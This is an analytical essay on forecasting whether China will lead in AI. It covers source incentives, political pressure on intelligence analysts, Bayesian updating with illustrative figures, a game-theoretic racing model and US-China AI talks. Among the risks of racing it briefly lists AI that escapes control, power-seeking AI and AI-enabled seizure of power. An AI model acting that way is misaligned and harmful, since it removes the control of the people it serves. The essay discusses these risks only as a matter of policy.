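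Alex Karp runs Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces. He said in June 2025 that "either we win or China will win", and two months later the US Army signed an agreement that lets it buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's products over ten years. Karp had talked like this for years, and the contract doesn't show that he was insincere. But his statement gives no probability, so it adds nothing to a forecast.

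Officers describe foreign threats to the same Congress that sets their budgets, which gives them a reason to emphasize those threats. When Adams, the DIA director, said that export controls were slowing China, he made the threat sound smaller, so that remark deserves somewhat more weight than his general warnings about AI.

Legislators use China to argue for opposite policies. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove. Supporters of the ban warned that without it America would lose the AI race to China. Other members cite China when they ask for stricter rules on chip exports. A legislator who raises a false alarm about China probably faces few consequences, since the date by which China is predicted to overtake usually falls after the next election.

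Critics of racing have interests too, including attention, funding and consistency with what they have already published. Abiri says the race story persists because it serves companies and politicians. He argues that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so giving up safety rules can't secure a lasting lead. A company asking for fewer rules could quote the same figures as proof of an emergency. Readers who distrust Abiri because he teaches at Peking University can still check his figures, which come from Stanford's AI Index.

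The Chinese government gains from looking strong to customers and investors, and from looking harmless to governments considering export controls. Premier Li Qiang's claim that Chinese models led the world's open-source ecosystem served the first purpose. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China had to face its gaps in AI. He was addressing officials he wanted to work harder, so the remark is better evidence of what he believes than a reassurance to foreigners would be. But state media published it, so he knew foreigners would read it.

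### Pressure on the analysts

Intelligence analysts are open to pressure because they can lose their jobs, even though they don't sell chips or run for office. In April 2025 the National Intelligence Council judged that Venezuela's government probably wasn't directing the gang Tren de Aragua in the United States. President Trump had claimed that it was, to justify deporting alleged members under a wartime law. The New York Times later published emails in which Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, asked for a rewrite so that nobody could use the document against her or the president.

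In May, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that unless she gave evidence justifying the dismissals, analysts would conclude that their jobs depended on agreeing with the president. The emails make his interpretation more plausible, but they don't prove why she acted.

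In June 2025 news organisations obtained a leaked early DIA assessment that American strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only months, although Trump had said that they "obliterated" the sites. The administration replied, correctly, that the assessment was preliminary and that the analysts had low confidence in it. The CIA's director then said that new evidence pointed to damage that would take years to repair. The leak had given the public one agency's first impression, and readers of any leaked assessment, including one about Chinese AI, should ask what the leaker left out.

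Two months later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence but gave no details. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the administration of treating intelligence as a loyalty test. The timing supports his accusation, but at about the same time Hegseth also removed two admirals who had nothing to do with the Iran assessment.

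In August 2025 Gabbard also announced that she would cut her office's staff by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. She called the office bloated, and members of both parties had wanted to reform it. Warner agreed that it needed reform but didn't trust her to carry it out.

As part of the cuts, Gabbard closed the Strategic Futures Group, which every four years wrote *Global Trends*, a public report that looked about two decades ahead. Her office said that the latest draft broke analytic standards and promoted a political agenda. The office didn't publish the draft, so outsiders can't judge these claims. With the closure, the public has lost the official forecast most likely to discuss superintelligence in the 2030s.

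Hegseth closed the Pentagon's own long-range unit, the Office of Net Assessment, in March 2025. Since 1973 the office had compared American military strength with that of rivals over decades. The Pentagon said it would reassign the staff, and Hegseth ordered a plan to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had criticised the office's contracts for years, welcomed the closure, while the Democrat Jack Reed called it short-sighted. Nobody can judge whether China will overtake the United States without examining both countries, as a net assessment does. A threat assessment describes only the rival. A rebuilt office would be useful if its analysts were free to tell the secretary that his priorities were wrong.

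The agencies' published sentence about China's AI aim for 2030 changed little between March 2025, before the dismissals at the council and the DIA, and March 2026. That suggests nobody forced them to change this judgement, but it is little help in judging whether analysts may have decided not to write other forecasts.

Political pressure could push an estimate of Chinese AI up or down. The administration likes to hear that America leads, which would push the estimate down, but it also cites Chinese competition as a reason not to regulate, which would push it up. Readers therefore can't correct for the pressure by adjusting the estimate in one direction, and should allow a wider margin of error in both.

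### The intelligence director takes charge of AI policy

On 4 October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, Director of National Intelligence since August, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group will coordinate government efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its other members run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology research and the government's personnel office.

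There is a reasonable case for choosing Clayton, who oversees the agencies that know most about foreign programmes and has experience of cybersecurity, though not of the technology industry. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* quotes him as saying that anyone facing something that is "both an opportunity and a threat" had better get their arms around it.

Jay Clayton has a stake in his agencies' assessments of whether China is catching up, because his task force has to keep America ahead. He had taken a side before his appointment. In September he rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on, KUNR reports. He has also said that "The risk of not being first is high", according to the Financial Express article *Who is Jay Clayton?*. An assessment that China wasn't racing would weaken his argument against a pause, and one that China had taken the lead would make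 him look as if he had failed. This doesn't mean that he will interfere with either, but analysts know what their director has said in public. His task force also had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which left little time for outside criticism.

Eastern Eye reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies, where the law allows, to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. If an agency wrote in 2027 that China aims to lead in "Super Intelligence", it might mean the same thing it meant by "AI" in 2026. A reader who didn't know about the order could take the statement as official evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

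### A Pentagon cell to track foreign AGI

In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed a dedicated analytical cell under the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to continuously monitor the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI and advanced AI for military and intelligence uses. Its staff would receive classified reporting from the DIA, the National Security Agency and the CIA, and write a classified assessment at least once a year. They would also keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, covering the people involved, the suppliers the programmes depend on and "assessed capability timelines".

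The amendment's prospects are uncertain. In July the House Rules Committee allowed members to offer it to the annual defence bill, with ten minutes for debate, but that doesn't mean the House adopted it. The House passed the bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to *US House passes defense authorization bill* (Gungor and Guldogan, 2026). MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists a new programme for reporting AI incidents among the bill's technology provisions, but doesn't mention the cell. Any House provision also has to survive negotiations with the Senate, where Democrats had blocked debate on that chamber's version. At the start of December congressional leaders were still settling the contents of the final package.

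The cell would fill a gap, because the agencies' public pages on AI don't mention AGI and CAISI can test only models it can obtain. Harrigan proposes that the Pentagon define levels of AGI so that intelligence collectors know what to look for. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would need graduate-level training or equivalent experience, and they would spend periods of at least 90 days at leading AI companies. Technical knowledge can prevent serious mistakes, as the Energy Department's specialists showed when they correctly identified Iraq's aluminium tubes.

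The gap has narrowed, though. In the previous year's defence bill, Congress had already told a Pentagon steering committee to analyse technologies that could lead to AGI, according to DefenseScoop (2025). With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a list of suggestions for the Senate's bill, makes the simpler proposal of adding an assessment of progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's yearly report on China.

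A permanent unit can acquire a stake in the threat it studies. If its analysts found that China had no serious AGI programme, Congress might question their funding. Harrigan would increase that stake by having the same cell recommend changes to export controls, propose countermeasures and find ways to keep America in the lead. The officer in charge would also have to assess the value of a secret Pentagon project to build AGI. Since 2025 that officer has reported to Emil Michael, who sits on Clayton's task force. An alarming assessment of China would help justify several of these activities.

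In a 1976 experiment, George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let outside experts known for their distrust of Moscow write a competing estimate of Soviet forces from the same secret evidence that government analysts used. The group, called Team B, found no sign of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one unnoticed. It also forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. Analysts hired to look for a secret AGI laboratory could likewise find no evidence of one and still suggest that it might exist.

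A small specialist unit seems worth having, but it would be better placed in the DIA than in an office that develops AI and might one day run an AGI project. Its analysts should assess foreign programmes and leave export controls and countermeasures to others. Harrigan asks for performance benchmarks, but not for probabilities that could later be checked against events. Congress could require those probabilities, along with a yearly statement of the evidence that China is *not* close to AGI, so that the analysts would have to look for it.

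## Combining the evidence and deciding what it justifies

After weighing each source, a reader still has to combine them into a probability and decide what that probability justifies. The example below uses the claim that a Chinese developer will have the best independently tested model at the end of 2030, which is narrow enough to check. The probabilities, ratios and costs in the calculations are illustrative.

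### From 10% to 31%

Start at 10%, the bottom of the range that the historical cases allowed. As odds, 10% is 1 to 9, or one chance that the statement comes true for every nine that it doesn't. As in the examples about China's intentions, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the statement is true / chance of seeing it if the statement is false

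To turn odds of *a* to *b* back into a probability, divide *a* by *a* + *b*.

Suppose American intelligence agencies report again that China aims to lead in AI by 2030. They would probably write this whether or not China will succeed, because they are describing a plan. If the chance of such a report is 99% when China will lead and 90% when it won't, the report is 1.1 times as likely in the first case. An initial estimate of 10% that China will lead, which is odds of 1 to 9, then rises to odds of 1.1 to 9, or about 11%.

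Suppose instead that in 2028 independent testers find the best Chinese model within a month of the best American one. That finding might have a 60% chance if China will lead at the end of 2030 and a 15% chance if it won't. The first chance is four times the second, so the odds of a Chinese lead rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the estimate rises from 10% to 31%.

By the same figures, the chance that the testers find no such thing is 40% if China will lead and 85% if it won't. That ratio of 0.47 lowers the estimate to 5%. Anyone who raises the estimate after a good Chinese result has to lower it after a bad one, or it will drift upwards whatever the tests show. The careful tests of 2026 found a Chinese lag of six to eight months, which is not near parity, so they don't justify the 31%.

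The conclusion depends as much on the starting estimate as on the test. Someone who began at 25% would reach 57% after the same result, so two people can agree completely about a test and still disagree about what will happen.

### Counting one source many times

In 2017 Chinese planners wrote that China should be world-leading in AI by 2030. American agencies reported this as China's aim, newspapers repeated the agencies' statement, and a politician might then quote the newspapers. A listener could easily think that four sources agree. If the listener started at 10% and gave each source a ratio of 2, the odds would rise from 1 to 9 to 16 to 9, or 64%. Even at a ratio of 1.1 each, ten articles repeating the agencies' statement would raise the estimate from 10% to 22%.

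Readers can avoid this by asking how much more likely the later report is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the earlier report exists. Newspapers report what the agencies write whether or not China is going to win, so a newspaper story about an assessment has a ratio of 1 for anyone who has already counted the assessment.

Sources can also overlap in part. Suppose British testers use their own tasks and confirm the American finding of near parity. Because they are testing the same model, they would probably agree with the Americans whether or not China will lead. If the chance of agreement is 90% when China will lead and 75% when it won't, the ratio is 1.2, and the estimate rises from 31% to 35%. Treating the British result as independent evidence, with another ratio of 4, would raise it to 64%.

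The starting estimate can also lead to counting evidence twice. Someone who chose 10% because Chinese models were about seven months behind in 2026 has already used that measurement and shouldn't update on it again.

### Multiplying steps that depend on one another

The strong claim about superintelligence is true only if five steps all happen. Multiplying their probabilities is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating each step separately usually makes the result too low, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together.

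Suppose there is an even chance that somebody finds a method that makes chips much less important. Suppose also that each of the five steps has an 80% chance of happening if the method is found and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that all five happen is the average of 0.8⁵, which is 33%, and 0.2⁵, which is almost nothing, so it is about 16%. Each step has a 50% chance overall, but multiplying five of these gives only 3%, about a fifth of the correct figure.

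Some of the steps make others less likely. If superintelligence were easy enough for China to build with few chips, American companies could probably build it soon afterwards, which would make lasting Chinese dominance less likely.

### Comparing the result with published forecasts

Published forecasts are hard to compare with these percentages because few include a probability. Schmidt forecast parity, Tom's Hardware projected a nine-month lag if distillation stopped, and Europe 2031 forecast only China's share of computing capacity. In November 2026, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he was defending the administration's export policy.

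A forecaster can convert a forecast of the lag into a probability that China will lead. Suppose the forecast is a lag of seven months at the end of 2030, with a standard deviation of six months. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true lag will be between one and 13 months, and a 12% chance that it will be below zero, meaning that China leads. With the same standard deviation, the chance that China leads is 7% if the expected lag is nine months and 31% if it is three months.

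An estimate near 10% fits the view that today's lag will roughly persist, and one of 31% fits the view that it will shrink by more than half. But nobody has much evidence about the right standard deviation, and widening it from six months to ten raises the 12% estimate to 24%.

### How much evidence a step needs

A 31% chance can be more than enough for one decision and far too little for another. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L should China take the lead, it is worth taking when

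probability > C / L

Better security that cost 1 unit and prevented a loss of 20 would be worth having at any probability above 5%. A crash programme that cost 30 and prevented a loss of 60 would need a probability above 50%. L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent, so a less effective precaution needs more evidence to justify it at the same cost.

A step that can be undone needs less evidence. If an export control is permanent, it might do 12 units of harm, but only 2 if the government drops it after a year. If it would prevent a loss of 20 units either way, the probability of that loss needed to justify the control falls from 60% to 10%, assuming the government really would drop it. Waiting can also be irreversible, because nobody can take back a stolen model.

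| Step | Main cost if the alarm is false | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring | Analysts' time and money | Easily |
| Protecting model weights | Money and slower work inside AI companies | Easily |
| Export controls | Lost sales and more customers for Chinese chipmakers | The rule can, but its effects on Chinese industry may last |
| Verified agreements | Slower development, and inspectors who learn secrets | A country can leave, but the inspectors keep what they learned |
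| Racing | Less time for safety, and perhaps a rival that races too | Hardly |

CNAS recommends that Washington develop a way to track both the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. This information is worth collecting if it could change a decision. The 2028 test in the example moves the estimate from 10% to either 31% or 5%. That could change the decision of a government that would act at 20%, but not of one that would act only above 50%.

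Protecting model weights is the easiest of these steps to justify. Good security also keeps out criminals and other governments, so the money isn't wasted if China never races.

Export controls are harder to judge. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading the controls by renting chips abroad (BIS, 2026). According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company with a Chinese parent access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is the performance of about 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule counts linked data centres together, and it can apply to chips that are already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such a company.

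Washington can withdraw a rule like this, as it did with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule in the same document, but Chinese chipmakers would keep the experience they gain in the meantime. A 10% chance that China takes the lead seems enough to justify keeping the controls that already limit its computing power. The case for each new control depends mainly on how much it would add, since one that Chinese companies can easily evade has a small L.

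C/L doesn't work for racing, because an American decision to race could itself change the probability that China races.

### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical game to show why competitors might neglect safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

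If the AI works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. In a disaster everyone gets 0, so losing the race is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be safe, but if it is too careful, the runner-up can win by being less careful. To do so, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff from winning. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be safer than

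s = Δ/e

or 1, if Δ is greater than e. With e at 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.6 runs a 40% risk of disaster, and one that is ahead by 0.3 runs a 70% risk.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of safety, which is the smaller of μ/(ne) and 1. The table gives the average risk of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
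|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and, surprisingly, when they know how far ahead or behind their rivals are. A leader that sees a rival close behind gives up most of its safety precautions, while one that sees a large gap can be more careful. The harm from close races outweighs the benefit from uneven ones.

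The model also shows how a false alarm could increase the risk of disaster. With e at 1, a leader that is actually 0.5 ahead can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If an exaggerated assessment of the rival convinces it that the lead is only 0.1, it will cut safety to 0.1, and the risk of disaster will rise from 50% to 90%. An accurate assessment that the rival is far behind would have made the leader more careful.

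These percentages aren't predictions about the United States and China, because the model rests on strong assumptions. It allows only one winner, and each team chooses its level of safety only once, which is why *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) calls it static. Precautions always slow a team down in the model, although real customers may prefer a safer product. Real developers can change course when they see what a competitor has done. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that share a risk of disaster and see a rival's internal progress only after a delay, which is closer to how companies behave when they hold back their best systems.

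Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the racing model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a game chose between safe and unsafe development. Those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Governments have far more to lose than players in a game, which might make them either more careful or more frightened of losing.

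The model is not a good reason for the United States to stop monitoring China. If the American lead is substantial, as the 2026 tests suggest, knowing this should make caution easier. The model is also a reason to widen a lead in ways that don't require rushing, such as better security, which makes theft harder and leaves American developers more time for safety work.

### The case for racing, and the replies

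Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the strategic case for racing as a table of payoffs, in which higher numbers are better.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

Whatever China does, the United States gets more by racing. If China doesn't race, the United States gets 4 by racing instead of 3. If China does race, the United States gets 2 by racing instead of 0. China faces the same choice, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

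Supporters of racing also argue that AGI could cure diseases and raise incomes, so every year of delay would postpone those benefits. They add that slowing down might not make AI much safer. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as their developers intend, need advanced models to study, and those models may help with the research.

Aschenbrenner argues that safety is a reason to compete, because a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it and spend the time on alignment, while a country with a rival right behind it can't. The racing model supports this argument, since a larger Δ allows more safety. But the benefit comes from being far ahead. If both countries speed up by the same amount, the lead in months stays the same and each has less time to study its models.

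Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead in this way, because the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. They also think Aschenbrenner too readily assumes that China would do nothing while America extended its lead. A supporter of Aschenbrenner could answer that a later administration might be more careful, and that a Chinese lead would be no safer.

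Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's main objection is that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. They list five dangers:

- AI that escapes control
- a group that uses AI to seize power
- a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first
- a series of smaller shocks that together cause a collapse
- a gradual transfer of power from people to machines

These dangers depend on different assumptions, so a reader who dismisses one of them still has to consider the others.

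Such dangers could change the payoffs enough that racing is no longer always the better choice. Suppose racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, and racing together is worth 1 instead of 2. The United States then does better by holding back if China holds back (3 against 2.5), and by racing if China races (1 against 0). Racing is the better choice only if the chance that China will race is greater than one in three.

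The evidence about China's intentions matters most here. The discussion of those intentions used invented figures of a 15% chance that China was already racing and a 38% chance that it would have started within three years. The next table shows the average payoff to the United States at each of these probabilities, and in a case where China will probably race whatever the United States does.

| Chance that China races if America holds back | America holds back | America races, and China doesn't react | America races, which raises the chance to 80% |
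|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.55 | 2.28 | 1.30 |
| 38% | 1.86 | 1.93 | 1.30 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

At 38%, racing is slightly better if China ignores it and clearly worse if it provokes China. At 80%, racing is better because China would probably race anyway. So much of the dispute is about whether Beijing's choice depends on Washington's. Supporters of racing can note that China began its drive for chips in 2014, long before the American controls. Critics can cite the experiment, in which people responded to their opponent's choices. CNAS judged in August 2026 that AGI was moving up Beijing's priorities but was not the guiding goal of China's AI community, "at least not yet". That suggests Beijing hasn't fully decided and American actions could still affect its choice.

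The other large disagreement is about how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Rendall and his co-authors cite, 40% saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. AI that seeks power wouldn't necessarily get it, and Rose Hadshar, in a review quoted in the same paper, found it hard to be very confident either way. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe near zero should use payoffs closer to the original ones. But Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials in a race could tolerate even "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind.

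A race could also lead to war before anyone builds superintelligence. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and both countries are already preparing for a conflict there.

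The case for racing is weak on the evidence available in 2026. Racing is justified only if China is very likely to be racing already, or to start soon, whatever America does, and if the risk of losing control is low. Neither condition is well supported. Racing is also the hardest of the five steps to undo, so it should require the most evidence.

### Agreements and the US-China dialogue

Both countries could escape the dilemma by agreeing to limit dangerous development, but only if each could check that the other was keeping to the agreement, and their talks haven't got that far.

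Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and President Biden agreed that people should keep control of nuclear weapons, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University recounts in the collection by Xiao and colleagues. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* that Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the new dialogue and held its first session during trade talks in September.

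After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced that they would hold the next exchange in or by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". Neither announcement limits what a country may build or allows inspections.

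The agenda is more ambitious than the announcements. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In a November speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he added that he expected the countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Exchanging methods is useful, but neither country would learn from it what the other had built in secret.

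After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Even a written agreement would be hard to verify, because the same software can wait for an officer's approval or act without it. An officer could also approve whatever the machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless there were clear limits on which decisions must stay with people.

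A binding treaty looks unlikely. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi gives up little by taking this position while China is behind, since limits on the most advanced AI would hold back the leader first. His offer may still be sincere, and the United States could test it by proposing something specific and checkable.

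Large data centres are probably the best place to start, because they are hard to hide and inspectors could count their chips. But Rendall and his co-authors expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors couldn't track. Sun doubts that the two countries can soon be open about their most sensitive military systems, and suggests beginning with less sensitive subjects.

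Even without verification, the incident channel seems worth having. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that governments may find it increasingly hard to tell a malfunctioning AI from a deliberate attack. If a Chinese or American AI agent broke into the other country's networks by accident, a quick explanation could prevent retaliation, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it. The channel costs almost nothing, so even a small chance of such an incident would justify it.

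### What should change the estimate

The table uses the earlier statement about the best independently tested model at the end of 2030. Each row starts again from 10%, and the ratios are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

| Observation before the end of 2029 | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests on unseen tasks show near parity | 4 | 31% |
| All leading American developers pause for a year, and Chinese ones don't | 3 | 25% |
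| Chinese factories make over 10 million H100-equivalents in a year | 2.5 | 22% |
| China steals the weights of an unreleased American model | 1.5 | 14% |
| An official assessment states China's aim again | 1.1 | 11% |
| The PLA shows new drones at a parade | 1 | 10% |
| AI doubles the pace of American research but not of Chinese research | 0.4 | 4% |
| Independent tests put China more than a year behind | 0.3 | 3% |

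A reader who sees several of these things happen shouldn't just multiply their ratios. More Chinese chips would be one cause of near parity, for example, so someone who has already counted the chips should give the test result a ratio below 4. The theft has a fairly low ratio because a model stolen in 2028 could be well out of date by the end of 2030. A theft just before the deadline would deserve a higher ratio.

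An official assessment could matter much more than this if it contained new information. If the agencies gave a probability that China would succeed, named their evidence and stated their confidence, readers would have reason to raise or lower their own estimates substantially.

Signs that China is racing to superintelligence don't belong in this table. Some of them, such as leading laboratories no longer publishing, could even make the statement less likely to come true, because independent testers can't rank a model they can't obtain.

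Writing the ratios down before the news arrives helps, because almost any ratio can seem reasonable after a startling launch. A reader who had already settled on 4 for an independent test would at least notice being tempted to give the developer's press release the same weight.
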